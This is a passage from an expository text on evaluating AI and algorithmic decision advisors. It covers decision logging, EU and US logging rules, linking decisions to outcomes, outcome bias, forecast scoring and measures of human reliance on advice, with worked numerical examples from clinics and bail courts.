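Many tools may record a response only when the user clicks a button. Suppose an advisor makes 1,000 proposals, and clinicians accept 300, decline 100 and ignore 600. A log of clicks would contain 400 entries and show 75% acceptance, although clinicians accepted only 30% of the proposals. The software should therefore create an entry when the advisor makes a proposal and add the response if one comes, so that an entry with no response shows that the clinician ignored the advice.

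People also decide outside the tool. A doctor may agree on a treatment with a colleague in the corridor, or close the advisor's window and telephone the pharmacy. The final decision should therefore be logged from wherever it takes effect, such as the prescription system or the court's orders, rather than from what the user clicked in the advisor's window. The evaluator can also compare totals to find missing decisions. If the pharmacy dispensed 5,000 prescriptions in a month and the log contains 4,200, 800 are missing, and she can check whether they involve unusual patients. A clinician in the group without advice may also consult a chatbot on her own phone, which is harder to detect. Her decisions then include some AI advice, so the clinic's advisor appears to add less.

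When the advisor is an AI agent, developers may let the agent write the log itself. Agno's *Decision Logs*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, describes an agent with one function for recording a decision and its reasoning and another for adding the outcome later. In the sample program, a user asks an engineering advisor whether a new billing service should use Postgres or DynamoDB as its database. The developer has instructed the agent to log its recommendations as decisions. In a second session, the user reports that the team chose Postgres and that the migration went smoothly. The agent then has to search its log for the earlier decision and attach the outcome.

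The design links recommendations to outcomes, which many logs never do, but its records can be incomplete or wrong. Agno states that the agent logs decisions deliberately and that no automatic process extracts them from the conversation. If the agent fails to log a recommendation, the case is missing from the log, and this may happen more often in long or confused conversations, where the agent's advice may also be worse. Outcomes are recorded only if users come back to report them, and people whose migration failed may have moved to another tool. The agent might also attach an outcome to the wrong decision. Because the agent logs its own recommendation as the decision, an evaluator would need another source for what the team would have chosen without it. The missing entries are easy to fix. The program that calls the agent can write an entry every time the agent answers, whether or not the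 agent classifies its answer as a recommendation, and the agent's own notes can supplement that record.

Recorded reasons for rejecting advice can easily be meaningless, because a busy clinician who has to pick one from a menu before she can continue may click whatever is at the top. An evaluator can detect this by having the software shuffle the menu. With four reasons in random order, each position should get 25% of the clicks. If the top position gets 55%, about 40% of users may be clicking it regardless of what it says, because those 40% plus a quarter of the remaining 60% make 55%. The clinic would do better to let people skip the question and to ask for a sentence of explanation in a small random sample of cases, which would produce fewer reasons but a larger share of true ones.

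Privacy limits what a clinic can keep, since a complete log contains patients' medical details and a record of each clinician's mistakes. If the man with the swollen calf turns out to have a clot, the entry will show that his clinician would have sent him home to rest. If she expects a manager or a lawyer to read the log, she may protect herself by writing "strain, consider scan" as her provisional decision every time. Her provisional decisions would then look better than they really were, and the advice would appear to change her decisions less than it did.

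Clinics can reduce this risk by replacing names with codes, keeping the key with someone outside management and agreeing in advance that nobody will use provisional decisions for discipline. A court may still be able to demand the log. Deleting entries early protects people better, but if the clinic deletes an entry before the patient's outcome is known, it can't include that patient in the analysis.

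### What the rules require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US rules on health software require anyone to record the outcome of a decision, so an organisation that wants to know whether its advisor helps has to design most of the log itself.

The AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many tools for screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 12*, in its wording before an amendment of July 2026, requires these systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use and after its sale. The article sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It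 has no such list for hiring tools, and it doesn't mention final decisions, what a recruiter would have chosen alone or outcomes, though outcomes might well be useful for monitoring.

Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month minimum. Six months is often too short for measuring the value of advice. An employer that judges new staff after a year, for example, needs to keep the log of the hiring decision for at least that long.

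None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by safety laws. The amended *Article 113* moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. According to the preamble of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

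The American rule comes closer to a decision log. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but eligible providers need certified software to earn higher Medicare payments. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites survey data in which 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified software in 2024.

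Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), certified software must let users give electronic feedback on some kinds of decision support. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists the minimum contents of the feedback record: the intervention, the action taken, any feedback from the user, the user, the date and the location. These fields cover the proposal and, roughly, the response to it, but not a provisional decision, a propensity or the patient's outcome. The software only has to make feedback possible, so a clinician can ignore an alert without giving any.

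The feedback requirement covers only "evidence-based" decision support, such as a reminder that applies a clinical guideline. The rule puts models that learn from data in a separate, "predictive" class. A language model like the one behind AI Consult would therefore be exempt, although the value of this kind of advisor is the least certain.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule published on 28 October 2026, cuts back ONC's certification requirements and takes effect on 28 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule keeps the feedback requirement under a new paragraph number. But it removes requirements for the software to support information about where decision support comes from, and for developers to manage the risks of predictive tools.

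Technical standards may eventually settle some of what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, contains a model of what to record about each event. It is referred to in prEN 18229-1, a European standard that companies are meant to use to show that they comply with the AI Act. On 5 June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one its enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on it. In September, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed the international standard as a final draft, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the planned date for its European edition.

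According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, the European draft covers changes inside an AI system, such as in its data or performance, and changes around it, such as in its users or environment. The draft also specifies which events deployers need for monitoring. VDE's summary doesn't mention the user's final decision or its outcome. A company could add both to such a log, but the published descriptions of the two standards don't indicate that it would have to.

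## Linking decisions to later outcomes

Once the clinician signs the order, the log entry for the man with the swollen calf lacks only his outcome. Before looking at any results, the clinic has to decide which outcome to count and how long to wait for it. Otherwise the evaluator can choose, perhaps without noticing, the outcome and deadline that favour the advisor.

### Joining the two records

The clinic might choose "emergency admission or death within 30 days of the visit" as its outcome. For the visit on 11 June, this window closes on 11 July, the date in the advisor's forecast. The evaluator collects records of the patients' admissions and deaths, matches them to log entries through the case identifier, and keeps those that fall inside each window. Some matches need judgment, for instance when two patients share a name and a birthday, so whoever makes them shouldn't know which visits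 had advice. If a patient visits twice in June and then goes to hospital, the admission can fall inside both windows. The clinic should write down a rule for such cases before the study begins, for example counting the admission only for the earlier visit.

Hospitals may file their records weeks late. An evaluator who counts too early will miss some admissions, mostly recent ones. If the developer updated the advisor last month, the new version will look safer than the old one simply because a smaller share of its admissions has been recorded. She should leave out visits whose follow-up period has not ended and allow the same extra time, perhaps two months, for every visit's records to arrive.

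Some patients leave partway through a window. The clinic knows they had no admission before they left, but not what happened afterwards. Statisticians call this censoring. Suppose 1,000 patients go home to rest, and 20 have an emergency admission in the first 15 days. On day 15, 200 others move away, and 8 of the remaining 780 have an admission by day 30. Assuming that nobody who moved had a later admission gives a risk of 28 in 1,000, or 2.8%, which is too low. Leaving them out gives 28 in 800, or 3.5%, which is too high because it ignores the 15 days they spent without an admission. The usual solution is to calculate the risk in each half of the window among the patients still present. The chance of getting through both halves without an admission is 980/1,000 × 772/780, or about 97.0%, so the risk is 3.0%. This assumes that the patients who moved faced the same risk as those who stayed.

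If a patient never answers the telephone, the trial may have no outcome to record. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each group and can't reach 50 in each. Among those it reaches, treatment fails for 20 with the advice and 30 without. If treatment failed for every missing patient in the advice group and none in the other, the total failures would be 70 with the advice and 30 without. In the opposite case, they would be 20 and 80. The advice could have caused four extra failures per hundred patients or prevented six. The truth is unlikely to be so extreme, but a trial looking for a difference of one percentage point needs to know why 5% of its patients are missing.

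### The length of the window

A short follow-up period can miss harm that a decision causes later. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2016) compares people awaiting trial in the United States whose bail cases went, largely by chance, to stricter or more lenient judges. Detention reduced missed court dates and crime before the trial. But it had no detectable effect on future crime, and it made conviction more likely, mainly because more people pleaded guilty. The paper also reports suggestive evidence that detention reduced formal employment.

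An advisor whose only effect is to persuade judges to detain more people would appear to reduce crime and missed court dates if the evaluator tracked outcomes only until the trial. An evaluator who tracked them for several years might find no effect on crime, and would count the extra convictions and lost jobs against the advice.

Longer windows also add noise. Suppose advice about leg pain lowers emergency admissions in the first month from 30 to 20 per 1,000 patients and has no effect after that. Over a year, another 100 patients per 1,000 in each group are admitted for unrelated reasons, so the totals are 130 and 120. The difference is still 10, but by the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting it takes about 17,500 patients per group instead of 3,900. The clinic can base its main window on how quickly the illness develops and specify a longer one in advance as a check.

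### Missed court dates

A bail judge's log will always lack some outcomes because of the selective labels problem. People can miss a court date only if they are free, so the log can't show whether those in jail would have turned up.

Suppose that without an advisor a judge releases 80 of every 100 people, and 12 of them miss a court date. With the advisor, she releases 60 of 100 similar people, and 6 miss one. The rate among released people falls from 15% to 10%, but this doesn't establish that her decisions improved, since she could prevent every missed date by jailing everyone. If the advisor's only effect was to make her jail 20 more people, then 6 of those 20 would have missed their dates and 14 would have come to court. We can't tell from the log which 14 they were, or how the 20 people she would have jailed either way would have behaved if released.

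In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out that some kinds of case may never have a visible outcome. For example, someone arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release. The researchers studied a similar gap at a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Their data showed whether a child went to live outside the home within 730 days, but only for investigated calls. To fill the gap, the researchers trusted the staff's decisions where they were consistent. If a call had less than a 5% chance of being investigated, they assumed that the child would have stayed at home.

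That assumption may help to train a model, but it is a poor basis for judging an advisor. If staff consistently overlook one kind of danger, an advisor that points it out would count as wrong every time. It is safer to add an outcome that can be recorded whatever the decision-maker chooses. Employment is one, because people can have or lack a job a year later whether they went home or to jail.

### Re-arrests and other proxies

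Court files record missed hearings directly, but they show crimes only through arrests. Police fail to catch some offenders and arrest some innocent people, so a re-arrest is a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for a new crime.

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a causal diagram to separate the outcome that matters (*Y*\*), such as a new crime, from the recorded proxy (*Y*), such as a re-arrest. Arrows run from the decision to both, because jailing someone affects whether they can commit a crime in the community and whether police can arrest them there. A measurement connects *Y*\* to *Y*, and it can be systematically wrong.

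Suppose 20% of released people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new crime. Police arrest half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, so the re-arrest rates are 10% and 5%. An advisor that recommends jail more often in the heavily policed neighbourhood would appear to be right, although people there are no more likely to offend. Collecting more cases would make the estimated re-arrest rates more precise but would not correct this error.

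A decision can even move the proxy and the outcome in opposite directions. Guerdan and colleagues mention that enrolling patients in a treatment programme can raise the cost of their care while improving their health. An evaluator who used cost as a measure of illness would conclude that advice to enrol them did harm. The clinic would make the same mistake if it counted diagnosed clots, since advice to scan more legs will lead to more diagnoses. Emergency admissions and deaths are better outcomes to measure.

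Guerdan and colleagues recommend checking whether a model that predicts one proxy well also predicts others, such as violent re-offending or failure to appear in court. They also describe the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which the evaluator imagines that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns remain. For example, even perfect predictions of re-arrest would partly reflect where the police patrol.

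### Heeded warnings

Good advice can look wrong even when the clinic measures the outcome perfectly. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical alarm for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alarm predicts dangerously low blood pressure within the next six hours. If clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall dangerously low, the log contains an alarm with no event after it, just as it would after a false alarm.

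Suppose the alarm sounds for 100 patients, 40 of whom would have had the event without extra treatment. Clinicians prevent 30 of those 40 events. The log then records the event in only 10 of the 100 patients, so the alarm seems to be right 10% of the time instead of 40%. If the treatment had not worked, the alarm would have seemed right 40% of the time.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this error. When alarms raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of alarms that seemed correct was off by about 65% of its true value, although the model was as good as before. They propose a correction:

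true share = observed share − (effect of the alarm on the event rate / share of patients with an alarm)

In the example, the alarm lowers the event rate among all 1,000 patients by 3 percentage points and sounds for 10% of them, so the true share is 0.10 − (−0.03 / 0.10) = 0.40. The −0.03 is hard to find. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment, which requires data on everything that influences both who receives treatment and who has the event.

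The clinic can avoid that requirement because it runs its advisor at every visit but shows the proposal at only half. The predicted event should follow about 40% of the alarms that nobody sees. Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding the output raises ethical concerns once clinicians depend on the tool. Records from before the tool existed cannot fully replace withholding the output if the alarm runs repeatedly. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) explains that a real alert would have changed the patient's later data, so a test on old records feeds the model readings that might never have occurred.

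An alarm may also have a poor record because it is inaccurate. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a study in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool used in hundreds of American hospitals, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. A hospital that found similar figures in its own log would need to compare them with results from the group without displayed alarms to learn how much of the apparent failure was real.

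Harmful advice can also look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives a patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. It therefore withholds ECMO, the patient dies, and the forecast looks accurate in the log. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after a hospital adopts it and still do harm. It also finds that a model becoming worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that using it helped.

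### Good decisions and bad luck

Ronald Howard, who named the field of decision analysis in the 1960s, distinguished good decisions from good outcomes. A good decision follows logically from the available options, what the decision-maker knows and what she wants. Because of luck, a good decision can still lead to a bad outcome, and a bad decision to a good one. If the man with the swollen calf faces a 1% risk of emergency admission after a blood test and a 3% risk after going home to rest, the test is safer. Yet about 97 of every 100 such patients who go home will have no emergency admission.

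People who know how a decision turned out struggle to judge it separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3, "incorrect and inexcusable", to 3, "clearly correct". In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Students rated the decision once after reading that the operation succeeded and once after reading that the man died. Both versions gave the same risks, so the outcome was not evidence of how good the decision was.

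Across seven such pairs of cases, the average rating was 0.70 points higher after a success. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of comparisons, the failed one higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the effect smaller.

Students might still have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with bets. Forty people read about a man choosing between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, and rated his choice from −30 to 30. They rated the gamble much higher when he won. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

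*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a larger effect. Doctors are also susceptible. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) asked 191 Dutch doctors to judge descriptions of emergency care, each randomly assigned a good outcome, a bad outcome or none.

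| Decision or care | Measure | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's heart surgery decision (Baron and Hershey) | Mean, −3 to 3 | 0.85 | Not tested | −0.05 |
| Gamble for $300 (Baron and Hershey) | Mean, −30 to 30 | 7.5 | Not tested | −6.5 |
| Heart surgery decision (Aiyer and colleagues) | Mean, −3 to 3 | 1.78 | Not tested | 0.68 |
| Care for abdominal pain (Plaum and colleagues) | Doctors who called it adequate | 88% | 84% | 44% |

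The Dutch doctors' ratings did not depend on the outcome in a headache case with excellent care, so outcome bias may be weaker when a decision is plainly good. Telling graders to ignore the outcome probably won't be enough to prevent the bias. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no showed the bias anyway.

Outcomes can be fair evidence when a grader doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, because a bad result may suggest that she overlooked a warning sign. Each log entry includes a copy of the notes, so graders have much less need to guess this from the outcome.

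### Grading the decision

A process measure is meant to grade the decision separately from luck in the outcome. The grader sees the notes as they stood at 10:41 and the clinician's final decision, but not what happened to the patient. She also shouldn't see the proposal or know whether the software displayed it, because she might otherwise reward agreement with the software.

A fixed rubric makes graders answer the same questions. For the swollen calf, they might judge whether the clinician considered a clot, arranged a suitable test in time, and told the patient when to return. Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* recommends such case-specific questions about the process of care. The clinic should write them before it sees the advisor's proposals, since a rubric that copies the advisor's preferences would favour every clinician who followed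 the advice.

In *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions*, senior physicians graded 15 to 20 randomly chosen decisions by each doctor who reviewed insurance claims. They rated each decision as appropriate, too lenient or too harsh, without knowing who had made it, and never graded cases from their own hospital. In *Appropriateness of Initial Course of Action in the Management of Blunt Trauma*, two experts independently judged how doctors had treated injured patients, and a third settled disagreements. But those experts saw every injury that a whole-body scan had revealed. If doctors had to act before such a scan, a grade based on its results partly reflects information they didn't have.

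Two graders can agree often by chance alone. Suppose each rates 80 of 100 decisions as adequate, and they give the same rating in 80 cases. If they had assigned those ratings at random, they would have agreed in about 68 cases, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The clinic would probably want to clarify its rubric before relying on such grades.

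Graders can agree closely and still be wrong if they share a bias. *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) reports that 42 anaesthesiologists who reviewed 48 mishaps agreed more than chance would explain on whether care was appropriate. But in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave anaesthesiologists cases that were identical except for whether the injury was mild or severe. The reviewers were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe.

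Decisions that earn good grades may not lead to good results, and process and outcome measures did diverge in the Nairobi trial of AI Consult. Graders using a rubric might give credit for a test that does patients no good. But a real improvement in decisions can also be too small to see in outcomes. Suppose patients do well after 82% of adequate decisions and 72% of inadequate ones, and advice raises the share of adequate decisions from 70% to 80%. If the difference in decision quality causes that 10-point gap, overall success rises by only one point, from 79% to 80%. By the usual rule of thumb for sample size, an evaluator needs about 300 decisions per group to detect the change in grades and about 26,000 to detect the change in outcomes.

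The reply depends on adequate decisions leading to better outcomes. The clinic can check whether they come before better outcomes among similar patients, but this comparison could mislead because sicker patients may also be harder to treat well. A rubric that rewards using a treatment has firmer support when randomised trials have already shown that the treatment works.

### Scoring the forecast

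The forecast attached to a proposal needs no grader. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Here are invented forecasts for three patients, each for the option that the clinician chose:

| Patient | Forecast of emergency admission | Admission? | Squared error |
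|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| B | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| C | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |

The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 3, or about 0.047. Forecasting 50% for everyone would have scored 0.25. Three cases are far too few to judge an advisor, but over many cases an advisor scores best by giving honest probabilities. If patients like B have a true risk of 30%, an advisor that gives 30% will average 0.21 on them, while one that gives 10% will average 0.25.

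An advisor can easily get a low score when the event is rare. If 3% of patients have an emergency admission, an advisor that forecasts 3% for everyone scores about 0.029 without distinguishing between patients. The evaluator should therefore compare the advisor's score with that constant forecast's score.

Scoring only the forecast for the chosen option also reduces the problem of heeded warnings, because a forecast of 3% after rest is then scored only for patients who went home to rest. But the clinician may send home mainly patients who look well, so a forecast that would be right if all patients were sent home may appear too high.

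A good forecaster may still be a poor advisor, because predicting who is at risk differs from predicting who will benefit from treatment. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients and can treat 100 of them. Half of the 200 have a 40% risk of death with or without treatment. The other half have a 10% risk, which treatment would cut to 2%. An advisor forecasts both untreated risks exactly and recommends treating the patients at highest risk. If the hospital follows this advice, 50 patients die on average, as many as with no treatment. Treating the lower-risk group instead would reduce the average to 42.

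## Measuring how far people follow advice

Outcomes can take months, but an evaluator can see the same day whether a clinician followed a proposal. Many studies of advisors therefore report uptake, meaning whether and how far the final decision moved towards the proposal. But high uptake doesn't make an advisor valuable, because people can follow advice that doesn't help them.

### Four measures of uptake

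In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the proposal differed from the provisional decision in 2,000, and the decision-maker switched to the proposal in 1,000 of those. Three common measures describe her uptake very differently:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the proposal, out of all cases | 90% | Whether she had already reached the same answer |
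| Acceptance rate | Proposals accepted, out of proposals displayed | 50% to 90% | How many accepted proposals changed her decision |
| Switch rate | Switches to the proposal, out of disagreements | 50% | Whether switching improved the decision |

Figures on how often judges agree with risk scores are agreement rates, so they too include cases in which the advice changed nothing.

The acceptance rate depends on which proposals the software displays. The user accepts 50% if it displays only the 2,000 that contradict her, and 90% if it displays all 10,000. A developer could therefore raise the acceptance rate by 40 points without changing any of her decisions.

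The switch rate leaves out cases where the person already agreed with the advisor, so it measures the advisor's influence better. But it doesn't count people who respond to a proposal by choosing something else, like the clinician who ordered a blood test instead of a scan for the man with the swollen calf.

When the decision is an amount, evaluators can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

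Suppose a clinician plans a dose of 100 mg, then prescribes 120 mg after the advisor suggests 140 mg. The weight is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100), or 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it fully.

The formula doesn't work if the advice equals the initial choice, and it gives erratic results if the two are close. If the clinician initially chooses 100 mg, the advisor suggests 101 mg, and she rounds up to 105 mg, the weight is 5. Averages can also mislead, since the mean is 0.5 both when all clinicians move halfway and when half adopt the advice and half ignore it. The weight also doesn't measure whether the final dose was right. Moving halfway was ideal if 120 mg is the best dose, but if 100 mg is best, she should have ignored the advice.

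### Over-reliance and under-reliance

To take account of whether advice is right, researchers usually sort cases into four groups. Here are 100 invented yes-or-no decisions in which the proposal contradicts the provisional decision:

| | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 75 | 5 (under-reliance) |
| Advice wrong | 18 (over-reliance) | 2 |

Over-reliance usually means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. This decision-maker over-relied 18 times and under-relied 5 times. She was right in 77 cases and would have been right in 80 if she had followed every proposal, so over-relying more often than under-relying does not mean that she should trust the advisor less.

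*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds the same contradiction in published studies. People with an AI advisor do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow its advice too little, but most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice.

The contradiction arises because the table depends on which proposals turned out to be wrong, while the decision-maker could know only how likely each one was to be right. In an example from Guo, Wu and colleagues' *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, a person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without an umbrella and 50 for carrying one on a dry day. If the chance of rain is 40%, she loses 30 points on average by carrying the umbrella and 40 by leaving it at home. Following advice to carry it is therefore a good decision, but on the 60% of such days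 that stay dry, it would count as over-reliance in the table.

### The rational benchmark

Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same facts of the case, provisional decision and proposal. She also knows how often the decision and the proposal are each right in similar cases, and chooses the one with the higher expected score. Her average score is the rational benchmark. People over-rely on the advisor if their switch rate is higher than hers, and under-rely if it is lower.

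Suppose an advisor disagrees with a clinician on 100 yes-or-no decisions. It reports high confidence in 50 of its proposals, of which 40 are right, and low confidence in the other 50, of which 15 are right. The clinician follows 40 of the high-confidence proposals and 20 of the low-confidence ones, and within each group she can't tell the right proposals from the wrong ones.

| Strategy | Right out of 100 |
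|---|---|
| Keep every provisional decision | 45 |
| Follow every proposal | 55 |
| The clinician's choices: follow 40 high-confidence and 20 low-confidence proposals | 61 |
| Best way to follow 60 proposals: all 50 high-confidence and 10 low-confidence | 71 |
| Rational benchmark: follow only the 50 high-confidence proposals | 75 |

Even the ideal decision-maker gets 25 cases wrong, and only better advice or more information could prevent those errors. The clinician makes 14 more errors because she uses the advice poorly. Four come from following 60 proposals instead of 50, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other ten come from following some low-confidence proposals while rejecting high-confidence ones, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by the most anyone could gain from combining the two sets of answers, here 75 − 55 = 20. Her reliance loss is therefore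 0.2 and her discrimination loss 0.5.

The two losses need different remedies. The clinic could recover about four cases by persuading her to follow fewer proposals. To recover the other ten, it would have to help her tell good proposals from bad ones, perhaps by showing her how often the advisor is right at each level of confidence.

Discrimination loss can have several causes. Jessica Hullman lists four ways people fall short of an ideal decision-maker. The clinician might start with a wrong idea of how accurate the advisor is, misread the confidence shown on the screen, combine the two incorrectly, or judge the risks correctly and still choose the wrong action.

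Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the advice didn't improve their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this hurt their results only a little, far less than following it on the wrong questions did.

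In another experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

The third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, is relevant to whether a clinic should ask for provisional decisions. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

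A benchmark can also show which facts people overlook. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* examines an experiment in which people judged whether videos were fake, before and after seeing a prediction from a model that was 65% accurate. Guo and colleagues calculated how well an ideal decision-maker would score given only a participant's answer, and how much also knowing a feature of the video would raise that score. Knowing whether a face flickered added more to unaided people's answers than any other feature, but added the least to the model's predictions, because the model had already used the flicker well and people hadn't. Showing people the model's prediction closed only part of the gap, so an explanation that points to the flicker might help more.

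To calculate a benchmark, an evaluator needs to know how both the provisional decision and the proposal would have turned out. This is possible in laboratory tasks but not from a clinic's log alone. If every case is unique, as with written reviews, an ideal decision-maker fitted to the same data would memorise the answers, making the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues obtain a lower estimate by grouping similar cases. Their method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the advisor's, so it doesn't cover the clinician who compromises on 120 mg.

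### Trusted explanations and worse decisions

Some evaluators ask people whether they trust an advisor, or test whether they understand it, instead of measuring their decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) checked whether such measures predict good decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. For each, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its answer either with photographs of four similar meals or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

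In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would answer. This is a proxy task, because it tests whether people understand an advisor without asking them to use its advice. Of these people, 62% said they would prefer the AI that showed similar meals. In another experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them received advice with both kinds of explanation. The proxy task did not predict which AI people preferred when they used the advice, as 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more.

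Trust was also a poor guide to performance. Participants placed more trust in explanations that listed ingredients than in those that showed similar meals, but the ingredient lists made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% with similar meals. When the AI was right, the figures were 81% and 78%, which was not a significant difference.

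Advice helped, since people given advice and explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 46% for people without AI. But the people given advice could have done about as well by accepting every answer from the AI. The groups were small, with 18 people in the group without AI, although Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

### Personal advice from a chatbot

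Many people can also follow advice in everyday life without a measurable benefit. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, run mainly by the government's AI Security Institute. Each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the model's instructions differed between these groups. A ninth group talked about hobbies and interests.

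Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Even among people who called their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed it. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share of people who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and life satisfaction into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly lower than the group that had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, this difference was no longer detectable. People whose model had personal details scored slightly higher than the other advice groups, but no higher than the hobby group.

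Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group, so the difference doesn't by itself show that the advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

The trial doesn't measure *V* for a chatbot compared with no chatbot, because the hobby group also used GPT-4o and received suggestions. It also doesn't show how many decisions the advice changed, because some people may have followed suggestions that matched their existing plans. Well-being after three weeks may be the wrong test of career advice, since its benefits could take much longer to appear.

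### Withheld advice and shared reasons

How often people follow advice can change even when its quality stays the same. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied advisors that sometimes abstain, or withhold advice. In their experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each question had two good answers, and whenever it gave advice, the AI recommended one of them. Participants answered, saw the advice and could then change their answer.

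One group received advice on every question. For the other, the AI abstained on two of the first six questions, after instructions explaining that it would advise only when this was likely to help. The researchers chose those questions at random, so the remaining advice was no better than before. On the last two questions, everyone received advice that contradicted their first answer, and the researchers measured how often people switched to it:

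| Participants | Advice on every question | Advice sometimes withheld |
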